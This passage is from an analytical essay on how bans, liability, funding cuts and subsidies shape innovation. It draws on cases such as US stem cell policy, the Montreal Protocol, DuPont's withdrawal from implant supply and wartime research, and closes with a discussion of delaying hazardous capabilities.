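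The recovery came mainly from researchers who could find other money or other partners. American institutions outside the top 25 universities recovered only in part after 2003, while output from the top 25 recovered almost completely. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors dropped in 2001 but was unaffected after that, unlike the number with only American authors. State governments also funded research, but New Jersey, the first to do so, made no grants until December 2005, after the recovery had started.

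In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted all papers on these cells up to 2010 and found no significant effect on the American total. The table shows how the world's papers were divided. "Constrained" countries, such as Germany, Japan and Italy, typically made some or all of this research illegal, while "flexible" ones, such as Britain, China and Israel, mostly allowed it.

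| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

These results are compatible with an early dip. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers Vakili and colleagues found came from the field's first five years, so even a severe drop in those years would hardly change the total. They also report that the policy did reduce American work on deriving new cell lines, the research it targeted.

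The legal limits in the constrained countries seem to have had a much larger effect than the American funding limits. If those countries' share of RNA interference research is a fair guide, they produced less than half as many stem cell papers as they otherwise would have. But much of this work may have happened elsewhere. People in China, India and Brazil told another researcher, Dominique McMahon, that American reluctance had made the field attractive to enter.

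### The ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Unlike the American stem cell policy, which left scientists free to do the same work with other money, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 took away the market for a product. It required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998, and governments later agreed to phase them out completely. CFCs, used in refrigerators, foams and solvents, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade.

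Companies had already started looking for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s, but they stopped around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign that governments would force anyone to buy them. A 1978 American ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays had led to almost no additional patents on the substitutes that refrigeration and other uses would need, since companies could switch to pump sprays.

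Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, searched American patents for 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared them with industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted CFCs, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400 percent over the earlier average of 5.4.

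That figure is probably too high, because about 40 percent of the patents named more than one of the substitutes and were counted more than once. When Dugoua counted each patent only once and compared the substitutes with a weighted mix of other chemicals, the increase was 135 percent, or 84 patents a year. Scientific articles rose by about 180 percent on the same basis. By both methods, patents rose clearly above the comparison group from 1989, only two years after the treaty.

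A very large expected price rise drove this response. Dugoua cites a 1983 forecast that merely holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 percent. Dividing 135 percent by those figures gives an elasticity of 0.14 to 0.27, but simple division understates the response to changes this large. If each one percent rise in price has the same proportional effect, the elasticity is about 0.36 to 0.48, close to the estimates from energy prices.

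Monthly patent filings for the substitutes rose gradually after the treaty, with no immediate spike. This suggests that companies had not already invented the substitutes and kept them secret, as some accounts hold, because they would then have hurried to patent them before their rivals did. The chemicals were already known, but companies still had to work out how to make them cheaply, whether they were toxic, and how to redesign equipment to use them. Patents also increased for substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never saw, so public anger about the ozone hole doesn't seem to explain the rise.

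Of the 566 companies that filed patents on CFC substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 percent of the patents. The leading companies were still mostly those with the most CFC patents, such as DuPont, which suggests that knowing the old chemicals helped companies replace them.

The treaty's effect on research into CFCs themselves is less certain. Dugoua points out that companies had less reason to find new uses for CFCs but more reason to recycle them and use less of them, and all three kinds of work would produce patents that mention CFCs. Similarly, carmakers responded to expensive fuel by continuing to improve petrol engines. Many of the replacements for CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase down some of those too.

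### When DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

Unlike the previous two cases, medical implants are an example of a field that shrank for a long time because one of its inputs disappeared. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had much more money to pay them. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits.

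Implants were a very small part of DuPont's business, so the sales weren't worth the legal risk. Galasso and Luo reproduce a January 1993 letter in which the company told its customers that the costs of dealing with implant makers had become "unpredictable and excessive". Other suppliers also stopped selling to implant makers, including those whose implants had caused no trouble.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared American patents on implants with those on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. The study excluded jaw and breast implants, so its results describe products such as heart valves and artificial hips. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to patents on other devices. The decline began in the first year and grew as more suppliers left the market. Applications to American regulators for high-risk devices also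 fell, perhaps by half, though that estimate is less precise.

The shortage of materials probably caused much of the decline. If implant makers' fear of lawsuits or patients' fear of implants had been the main cause, foreign companies would probably have cut back too, because they faced much the same customers and courts when they sold in America. But they could buy materials from suppliers abroad, and in British data, Galasso and Luo found no clear fall in implant patents by foreign applicants. American hospitals also didn't perform noticeably fewer implant procedures, as they might have if patients had become afraid.

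Little of the lost work went into other medical devices. Only 7 percent of patent holders were active in both groups, and Galasso and Luo calculate that shifts within those companies could explain at most 17 percent of the fall. Both highly cited and trivial inventions declined. DuPont's own research on the polymers did not fall, since nearly all of its customers were in other industries.

In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from most of these lawsuits if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting then took another four or five years to catch up with patenting of other devices. The supply problem may also have eased because implant makers had been looking for new materials and offering suppliers better insurance. No later burst of patents made up for the missing years. Galasso and Luo estimate that the devices patients never got would have been worth at least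 $4.1 billion a year, but this figure doesn't fully subtract the harm that faulty devices would have done.

Legal risk doesn't always discourage invention. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American companies with higher liability costs tended to do more research, perhaps because safer products would reduce those costs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that after lawsuits, medical device companies introduced fewer new products in the affected category but did not patent less. Their devices also seem to have become safer. A company that fears lawsuits over its own product can improve it, but the implant makers of the 1990s couldn't reduce the risk that DuPont saw in selling to them.

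### Nuclear power after the accidents

Nuclear power also lost customers after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the causes are harder to separate. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, conclude that the accident ended the growth of America's reactor fleet and held back innovation in nuclear physics. But American power companies had already sharply cut orders for new reactors in the mid-1970s, when construction costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. Some of the decline in invention would probably have happened even without the accident.

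The reaction was also much weaker in some other countries. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) examined 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that Three Mile Island had no negative effect on reactor construction worldwide. France and Japan, for example, built most of their reactors after 1979. A new reactor design had fewer possible buyers in America but still had a market abroad.

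Nuclear patents fell when companies cancelled planned reactors after Three Mile Island and the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Tighter safety rules had a mixed effect. More inspections were associated with more patents, presumably because inspectors found problems that engineers then had to solve, while orders to shut reactors temporarily were associated with fewer. Regulation meant to make reactors safer may therefore affect research quite differently from regulation meant to reduce their number, even if both make nuclear power more expensive.

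### What would a smaller research budget have cost?

Governments can also cut research funding without targeting a particular subject. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed reducing the NIH's budget by about 40 percent. Pierre Azoulay and three other economists asked in *Science* that year what might have happened if the agency had been that much smaller in the past. They used reviewers' scores on old grant applications to identify the grants that a smaller agency would have rejected. Then they checked whether the patents behind 557 drugs approved since 2000 cited research funded by those grants.

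About half of the drugs had such a link, but some of them might have been developed anyway, since a patent can cite dozens of papers and the inventors might not have needed any particular one. Only about 7 percent of the drugs had a patent that directly acknowledged NIH money, and only some of that money came from the threatened grants. The 7 percent figure probably understates the agency's importance, because a company can learn a great deal from public research without receiving a grant.

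In July 2025, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a permanent 10 percent cut in the NIH's funding for early research at outside institutions would reduce the number of new drugs by about 4.5 percent, or two a year. The full effect would take about 30 years to appear. The estimate implies an elasticity of roughly 0.44. If the same elasticity held for a 40 percent cut, about a fifth of new drugs would be lost, but nobody has observed a cut of that size for long enough to check.

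Researchers who lose public money also change what they produce. Tania Babina and colleagues studied sudden falls in federal funding for particular subjects at American universities and reported in 2023 that the affected researchers published less and started fewer high-tech companies. But they filed more patents, and private companies more often owned them. Private funding replaced part of the federal money and seems to have led to narrower work, because the lost papers were relatively basic and important while the additional patents were less valuable than usual. A government that cuts its funding may therefore be unaware of some research that continues.

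### Is a cut the opposite of a subsidy?

An elasticity of 0.44 for a smaller budget is close to many of the estimates for larger rewards, so researchers don't clearly respond more strongly to losses. A bigger difference is that a funder sets the size of a subsidy, but how much a field loses from a cut also depends on whether others replace the money. Suppose a government provides half of a field's money and withdraws completely, and the elasticity is 0.5. If nobody replaces the money, research falls by about 29 percent. If donors and other countries replace half of it, total funding falls by a quarter and research by about 13 percent.

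Stem cell scientists could get money from many places, but implant makers at first had no replacement for their materials. When a few large suppliers left, implant research fell by more than a third, although no government had banned it or cut its funding. A restriction therefore seems to have more effect when it reaches something that every researcher needs and few people can supply.

Switching costs also make it hard to empty a field with modest cuts. If researchers respond only to the ratio of expected grant money between two subjects, Myers's fourfold figure implies that a funder would have to cut the old subject's funding by three quarters to move a researcher to a moderately different one. But some scientists would stay and do less, and others would leave research, so a cut wouldn't necessarily produce more of the work the funder prefers.

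The evidence is mixed on whether research stops faster than it restarts. Implant patents began to fall within a year and took four or five years to recover after Congress acted. Work on CFC substitutes also stopped quickly around 1981, but companies were patenting heavily again within two or three years of the treaty. These companies could expect a guaranteed market, whereas the implant makers had to rebuild relationships with suppliers who had chosen to leave.

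### Restraint that had little to do with price

People sometimes hold back from a technology even when it looks cheap or profitable. The research group AI Impacts has examined several such cases, including geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Restraint on nuclear power may have worked partly through price, as Nielsen suggested, but price explains much less of the restraint on geoengineering and human challenge trials.

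The best-known form of geoengineering would put reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. Published estimates of its cost run to a few billion dollars a year, which is small compared with the damage from climate change, but scientists have done very few outdoor experiments. Harvard researchers planned to test equipment over northern Sweden in 2021. They called off the flight after representatives of the Saami people and environmental groups objected, and ended the project in 2024 without flying. A start-up did release small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

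In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such a trial can show whether a vaccine works while using far fewer people than an ordinary trial. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part in challenge trials for COVID-19 in 2020, but many ethicists and officials hesitated to infect anyone with a new disease that had no reliable treatment. British researchers infected their first volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. Governments were already spending billions on vaccines, so a larger budget would hardly have overcome the hesitation over infecting volunteers.

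AI Impacts chose its cases because restraint had occurred in them. The cases can show that restraint is possible and help explain how it came about, but not how often it works. Three successes could come from four attempts or four hundred. Estimating a success rate would require a list of attempts compiled regardless of outcome, including those where the technology was developed despite opposition.

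## Do incentives change what is invented, or only when?

Taking rewards away from research often seems only to delay it. American stem cell research dipped after 2001 and then recovered, and implant makers caught up once Congress had protected their suppliers. Subsidies and prizes may work the same way, bringing forward inventions that somebody would have made anyway. This seems roughly right for important inventions that many people can see coming. It's much less true of an invention's details, or of discoveries whose importance nobody recognised beforehand.

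### Inventions that several people made

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. People would still have had telephones if Bell had not filed that day. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled about 150 cases in which people had independently made the same discovery or invention. The sociologist Robert Merton called these cases multiples, and argued in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). In his view, most discoveries appear to have a single discoverer only because others stop working on them once somebody publishes. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them again.

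If Merton was right, a prize changes the date of an invention and the name on the patent, but not much else. Popp's suggestion that some inventions after the oil shock came "off the shelf" fits this view. In the 1999 version of his study, Popp also found that patents on new energy sources jumped in the year prices rose and then partly fell back, as they would if inventors were using up old ideas. This pattern is only suggestive, because the published version assumes that the effect of past prices fades smoothly and so can't show such a reversal.

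Merton himself thought that discoveries depend partly on what funders do. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that they become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough scientists are working on the problem. He was arguing against funders who regarded duplicate grants as waste. If they paid only one or two teams to work on a problem, he warned, its solution might become "anything but inevitable" for some time. Nobody knows how many scientists are enough, because historians usually know only who succeeded, not how many others tried.

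### How often would somebody else have done it?

Lists of multiples can't show how common multiples are, because they leave out inventions that only one person thought of and inventions that nobody made. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that avoid the first omission by counting all the ideas in a field or a sample.

In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the average project was half finished, that implies a risk of being beaten of about 2.5 percent over a whole project. Structural biologists usually deposit their protein models in a shared database before they publish, so the database shows when two teams have done the same work. In 2.9 percent of cases there, independent teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins. Patent disputes over who invented something first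 imply a far lower rate, about 0.02 percent.

Suppose a scientist abandons an idea, and the chance of somebody else publishing it is 2 to 3 percent a year. Clancy calculates a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. At 10 percent a year, which he considers more plausible for an important idea, that chance falls to 12 percent. Important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one.

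Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, found much higher rates of multiple invention among famous inventions. He took about 190 inventions from a Wikipedia list covering 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had described, attempted or built each one. He found such an effort for 105, and at least two successes or near-successes for 72. More than 30 people or teams in England and Scotland tried to build a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick operated his in 1831.

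Even important ideas are likely to be found later if fewer people look for them. If a funder drives away half of the people looking and the annual chance of discovery falls from 10 to 5 percent, the chance that nobody succeeds within 20 years rises from 12 to 36 percent. The discovery would probably still happen, but it could take a long time.

Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those that turn out to be important but didn't seem so beforehand, because few people are searching for them. Potter is less worried, since his list of historic inventions includes some of this kind and still has a high rate of multiples. But Clancy's concern seems justified, because Potter didn't calculate a separate rate for these inventions, and a discovery that everybody missed couldn't have made his list.

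A better test is to compare groups of scientists who can't read each other's work. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they became less alike each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematics also grew apart during the Cold War. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked every American he thought might know the answer, but Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

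If discoveries came in a fixed order, the two sides should have stayed roughly in step. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the war also gave each side different needs, and a paper's title shows its topic rather than its findings. Soviet ideas also don't seem to have transformed the overall quality of American mathematics when they arrived, perhaps because Americans had already learned of the most important ones or discovered them independently. Clancy concludes that the core of human knowledge would probably have developed in much the same way under different circumstances, but that its more specialized parts would not.

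### Were the duplicates really the same?

Many supposed multiples differ in ways that matter to the people who use them. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs, but he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time. Gustaf de Laval's steam turbine of 1882 was a different type from Charles Parsons's of 1884. Others weren't independent. Thomas Hancock apparently began work on vulcanising rubber after he obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter tried to exclude such copies, but he admits that independence is often hard to judge.

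In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for multiples in citation records instead. They selected 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later scientists cited the new paper without citing the old. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiples. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each published work in the 1930s that displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of mathematical proof. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs usually come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions.

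Two papers that displace the same paper aren't necessarily the same discovery, however. Church used a notation for functions and Turing described an imaginary machine, which gave later researchers different things to build on. Li and colleagues accept that Church's framework could have become dominant, and conclude from this that science would have advanced without Turing. That is probably true, but with Church's framework dominant, computer science could have developed differently.

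Their measure of displacement is fragile too. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that one missing citation can move a paper from the bottom of the scale to the top. The measure can also overlook simultaneous discoveries if one of the papers cites the other, and it may count some discoveries as simultaneous when they aren't.

Even when incentives can't prevent an invention, they can affect which version of it people get. The Clean Air Act of 1990, for example, changed what inventors tried to improve about sulphur scrubbers.

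### What wartime research left behind

The best evidence that money can change the direction of invention for decades comes from the Second World War. The American government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed more than 2,200 research contracts worth about $9 billion in recent dollars. The research included radar, the mass production of penicillin and early nuclear work. Because the programme was temporary, researchers can use it to study what happens to a field after funding ends.

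Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, compared clusters of patents, each made up of one American county's patents in one type of technology, such as electronics. They measured the share of each cluster's patents between 1941 and 1948 that the wartime office had funded. Before the war, patenting followed similar trends in the clusters that later received more money and those that received less. A cluster with twice the funded share had about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970.

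If the war had only made inventions happen sooner, patenting in the funded fields should have been unusually low afterwards. It fell when the war ended, but then grew rapidly. In the Massachusetts county that contains Harvard and MIT, communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war, fell back to their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

Gross and Sampat found that most of the later growth came from companies that had not taken part in the programme, and that it didn't come from patents citing the wartime inventions. Continued government funding didn't explain it either. The more likely cause is that engineers and companies gathered where others already had experience with the new technologies. This path dependence resembles models in which a temporary subsidy moves research permanently. The effect lasted longer than we would expect from estimates for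 the car industry.

Part of the growth was probably a change in where people invented. Patenting declined in clusters that had received little wartime money, which suggests that some of their work moved to the heavily funded ones. If an electronics company moves its laboratory from Ohio to Boston, the gap between the two places widens even though the total amount of invention stays the same. The whole effect came from counties that were already among the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s, so the money built on existing centres rather than creating new ones.

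But America's mix of inventions also changed. In the technologies with the most wartime funding, American patents after the war were over 40 percent higher than expected from patents in Britain and France. Electronics might have grown faster in America anyway, since the war had damaged the European economies far more. However, the wartime office chose projects for their immediate military use rather than their long-term promise. For example, it gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets because it regarded rockets as weapons for a later war.

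These results are strong evidence that the funding changed what Americans worked on for at least 25 years, but they don't show which inventions the world would have lacked without it. MIT, which ran the main radar laboratory, said its work had advanced the field by 25 years in five. That claim is about timing, and MIT had an obvious reason to make it, but even half that head start could influence what people invent next.

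### How long would a cut delay an invention?

Nobody has measured how long a given cut in rewards delays an invention, but a simple calculation can illustrate what it depends on. Suppose an invention needs a fixed total amount of research, and the amount that people do each year grows at a continuous rate g. At g = 0.10, research grows by about 10.5 percent a year. A government then permanently reduces the field to 70 percent of the size it would otherwise have been. Growing from 70 to 100 takes 3.6 years at this rate, so the smaller field is always about 3.6 years behind. For a lasting cut of fraction c, the formula is

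delay ≈ ln(1 / (1 − c)) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. At g = 0.50, or about 65 percent growth a year, the same 30 percent cut causes a delay of only 0.7 years. If research doesn't grow at all, the formula doesn't apply, and a project that would have taken 20 years takes 28.6.

The formula is also accurate only when most of the necessary research is still to come. If a field has long been growing at g = 0.10 and the invention is due in five years, researchers have already done about 61 percent of the work. The 30 percent cut then delays the invention by about 1.6 years instead of 3.6.

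We also need to know how much research falls when the reward does. If the elasticity e is the same for changes of any size, a market that shrinks by a fraction m leaves (1 − m)^e of the research, and the delay becomes

delay ≈ e × ln(1 / (1 − m)) / g

The table applies this to the estimates for new drugs, treating the number of new drugs as a measure of research.

| Elasticity | Market halved, g = 0.10 | Market halved, g = 0.50 | Market cut by 90%, g = 0.10 |
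|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (Dubois and colleagues) | 1.6 years | 0.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 0.94 (Acemoglu and Linn, adjusted for actual use) | 6.5 years | 1.3 years | 22 years |
| 4 (Acemoglu and Linn, unadjusted) | 28 years | 5.5 years | 92 years |

The last row applies an elasticity for the potential market to the actual market, which exaggerates the delay. Even without that row, the estimates for a halved market differ by a factor of four.

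The growth rates are only examples, and the calculation assumes that a cut leaves the growth rate unchanged. This is doubtful where each invention makes the next one easier. For a project that would need 30 years from scratch at g = 0.10, a 30 percent cut causes a delay of a little over three years, or about nine if the cut also slows growth to 0.08. The calculation also assumes that nobody replaces the lost research. If someone did, the delay would be shorter.

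A constant elasticity can't be used to determine whether a cut in market size would prevent an invention altogether, because it rules that out for any cut that leaves some of the market. Each further 1 percent cut removes the same percentage of the remaining research, so some always remains. At an elasticity of 0.23, a market that has lost 99 percent of its value would still support 35 percent of the original research. Real companies would probably give up much sooner, since none would knowingly spend $500 million testing a drug that could earn only $50 million. The equation also predicts no research if the market disappears entirely, although university scientists often study things that nobody pays to use.

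A cut in research can also prevent an invention if the field is already shrinking. Suppose researchers produce 100 units of work a year, and their output falls at a continuous rate of 5 percent a year. They will never produce more than 2,000 units. An invention that needs 1,500 would arrive after about 28 years, but a 30 percent cut from the start lowers the limit to 1,400, so the invention never arrives. In a growing field, the same cut would only delay it.

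### When the order of inventions matters

A delay can matter a lot even if an invention is certain to come. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, a vaccine that arrives 1.6 years earlier could save up to 160,000 lives. The order in which inventions arrive also matters when one protects against another.

Suppose that a dangerous technology is due in 10 years and a defence against it in 12, and that research on both has long been growing at 10 percent a year. A 30 percent cut in the dangerous research, starting now, would delay that technology by about 2.4 years, so the defence would arrive about five months before it. If the two depend on the same research and the cut slows both equally, the dangerous technology would still arrive about two years before the defence.

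Doubling the research on the defence would do more in this example, because the defence would then arrive in 7.7 years, more than two years before the danger. How much that would cost depends heavily on the elasticity. A funder would need to make the market for the defence about twice as large if the elasticity is 0.94, but about 20 times as large if it is 0.23. Paying for the research directly might be cheaper, if enough people with the right skills were available.

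A delay can also become permanent if something else solves the problem first. If scientists wiped out the mosquitoes that spread malaria before a vaccine was ready, for example, people might have no reason to finish the vaccine.

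## Would the same incentives work on hazardous capabilities?

A hazardous capability is a technical ability whose spread or misuse could cause very large harm. Incentives could probably delay research on one if companies were pursuing it for profit, and a delay would be useful if it gave other people time to finish a defence. There is much less reason to think money alone could stop anyone from developing one, because one successful team may be enough to cause the harm, and it may work in a country that has not changed its incentives.

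### Can anyone hold back a profitable technology?

Bostrom was pessimistic about this in 2002. In the passage Nielsen reproduces, he argued that if a technology is workable and could earn a lot of money, somebody will probably develop it whatever others do to stop them, because nobody can watch all the world's independent governments and companies. Bans are hardest to enforce on technologies that don't need rare materials or large factories. Bostrom accepted that an imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, since a small illegal factory does little damage. But a single breach of a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild could be fatal.

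A restriction can also draw attention to the danger. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom imagines that a physicist in the 1930s discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. The physicist can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and the explanation spreads the idea. If the government closes physics departments instead, the students it sends home will try to guess the reason, and some will succeed. A very specific tax or funding cut could have the same problem, because it shows people which research the government fears.

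Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans. A ban can be worth having even if it won't stop everyone who is determined to get around it. The evidence on CFCs supports Nielsen's view that politics can change a technology's commercial potential, since the Montreal Protocol removed most of a large and profitable market within a decade.

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or never built. States started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, and nobody built Edward Teller's planned bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because a weapon that somebody built is much easier to remember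 than one that was only planned.

Most of these examples don't contradict Bostrom, because the only likely customer was a government and the work ended when it lost interest. A better counterexample is the mechanised sawmill, which could have made money in England but which nobody there pursued for centuries. According to Maas, people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it. This shows that perceived legal risk can long delay a profitable technology, though England did eventually get sawmills. Maas also looked for cases of restraint, so his list can't show how often restraint succeeds, and he admits that it can be hard to tell whether people gave up a technology out of fear or because it didn't work.

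Bostrom seems right that nobody can reliably prevent a profitable technology forever. But his argument is weaker when a government only wants to delay the technology, and he thought people could influence timing.

### Making companies pay for the danger

Acemoglu's work suggests a more optimistic view, in which dangerous research is a market failure that governments can correct. Companies choose research that is profitable for them and have little reason to consider harm to others. American carmakers, for example, used their engineering progress to make cars bigger and more powerful. Dugoua and Moscona cite an estimate by Knittel that fuel economy could have risen by 60 percent between 1980 and the early 2000s if cars had kept their 1980 size and power.

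The same problem is worse for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a product would earn a company $1 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society would be better off without the product. But the company can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is at most $50 million, and the product looks like a good investment. A tax of more than $1 billion would make it unprofitable, provided the government knew enough about the risk to set the tax.

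In their 2012 model, Acemoglu and colleagues recommended combining a tax on the harmful technology with subsidies for research on the alternative. Politicians may prefer the subsidy alone, since companies rarely oppose subsidies. Dugoua and Moscona describe a 2019 model by Hart in which a carbon price alone achieves about 91 percent of the benefit of the best combination, and research subsidies alone only 36 percent. We can't get the right figures for other hazards from climate models, but relying on subsidies alone would be risky because the dangerous research could remain as profitable as before.

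A funder also has to choose what to subsidise. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues argued in *Differential technology development* (2022) that a funder can reduce the risk from a technology by speeding up other technologies that make it safer, protect people from it or replace it. The evidence is strongest for replacement, since cheap gas reduced solar research and the CFC treaty worked partly because companies could develop substitutes. Making a dangerous technology safer can backfire because more people may then want to use it, as might happen with pollution filters.

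Slowing all research would be a much blunter policy. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Clancy weighed the benefits of scientific progress to health and income against forecasts of how much harm engineered pandemics might do. The benefits were clearly larger when he left out the small chance that such a pandemic would end civilisation. When he included it, the answer depended on how much weight people give to the distant future and which of the widely differing forecasts they believe. This is a good reason to discourage only narrow areas of research, if anyone can identify the right ones.

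### When one success is enough

Elasticities describe how the total amount of research changes, which is useful when harm grows with how much people use a technology. They are less useful when harm depends on whether anyone succeeds at all.

Suppose 20 teams are working on a hazardous capability, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of succeeding within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent. To reduce it to 10 percent, a government would have to stop 19 of the 20 teams. If the number of teams responds to the reward with an elasticity of 0.5, that would require cutting the reward to 1/400 of its original level. Many companies would quit long before the reward fell that far, but the teams that stayed might be the ones that cared least about money.

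The estimates from energy and medicine mostly describe companies that hoped to sell something, which is a serious problem for applying them to hazardous capabilities. A military laboratory doesn't need customers, and a scientist may care more about being first than about getting rich. Someone who intends to cause harm may not respond to a tax at all.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about people who would use a dangerous technology to destroy civilisation. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from easily misused technologies by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because we don't know how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are a million of them, and the number needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on up to a million. Halving the group helps only if the number needed is between 500,000 and a million, which has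 a probability of about 5 percent. If there are only a thousand such people, the same reasoning gives 10 percent.

Bostrom is more hopeful about the first few years after a discovery, when using it may still require expert knowledge and special equipment. During that time, screening the staff of a few laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk. Delaying research that makes the technology easier to use could extend this period, even if the discovery can't be undone.

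### Research with both safe and dangerous uses

A government can tax or subsidise a category of technology only if it can define that category, and informed people often disagree about which technologies are dangerous. Nielsen has heard some people call brain-computer interfaces obviously protective, because they might help humans keep up with advanced AI. Others consider them obviously dangerous, because a company or government might use them to control people. Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective overall, but he can imagine exceptions, such as an attacker who vaccinates his own side before releasing a disease.

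Research on a defence can also speed up development of the threat it is meant to counter. About half of the extra patents from American medical research grants were for diseases other than the intended one, which shows how readily knowledge spreads between subjects. If a defensive project produces methods that are equally useful to an attacker, both the defence and the threat may arrive sooner, with no change in which comes first.

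Opinions about what is dangerous also change. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He recognised its dangers but thought it could help protect people from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, though he finds it plausible that such AI may be essential for safety. A funder who offered prizes based on Bostrom's list would have paid people to speed up a technology that many now fear.

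Ćirković hopes that a map of possible technologies could help people spot such dangers earlier. He compares the task to repairing a car, which requires knowing how the main groups of parts work together and which are likely to fail, but not every detail of every part. One objection is that mechanics have seen many broken cars, whereas nobody has seen the technologies of the next century. Ćirković replies that people have often been wrong about what is impossible to know, as Auguste Comte was when he thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Such mistakes are a reason to attempt the map, but they don't suggest that it would be ready in time to guide taxes and subsidies.

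Companies would have a reason to get around even a good definition. Drug companies redefined common diseases as rare ones to qualify for subsidies, and a laboratory could similarly describe hazardous research as something else to avoid a tax.

### If other countries don't join

One country can do a lot to change the research done within its own borders. *Does foreign environmental policy influence domestic innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre and Glachant, 2013) studied this for wind power, using patent counts to measure invention and the amount of wind electricity a country generated to measure how strongly its policies supported demand. Inventors responded to policies both at home and abroad, but the marginal effect of policies at home was 12 times as large.

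If this also held for a hazardous technology, a country that removed its own market for the technology would reduce research considerably at home but only slightly abroad. Total research would therefore fall considerably only if most of the researchers lived in that country.

Research abroad could even increase, as it does after a carbon tax in the model from Hémous's *The Dynamic Impact of Unilateral Environmental Policies*. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence from wind power, because polluting industry can move to a country without the tax, while wind turbines have to stand where the policy creates demand for their electricity. The risk of moving research abroad is therefore greatest when people can easily buy the technology from another country or move the business that uses it.

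*The Unilateral Implementation of a Sustainable Growth Path with Directed Technical Change* (van den Bijgaart, 2015) models what a group of countries can do when most innovation happens outside it. In the model, the group may need to move clean production to the other countries to give inventors there a reason to work on clean technology. For a hazardous capability, the equivalent would be to help other countries build an industry around a safer alternative, though that would be of little use against a government that wanted a weapon.

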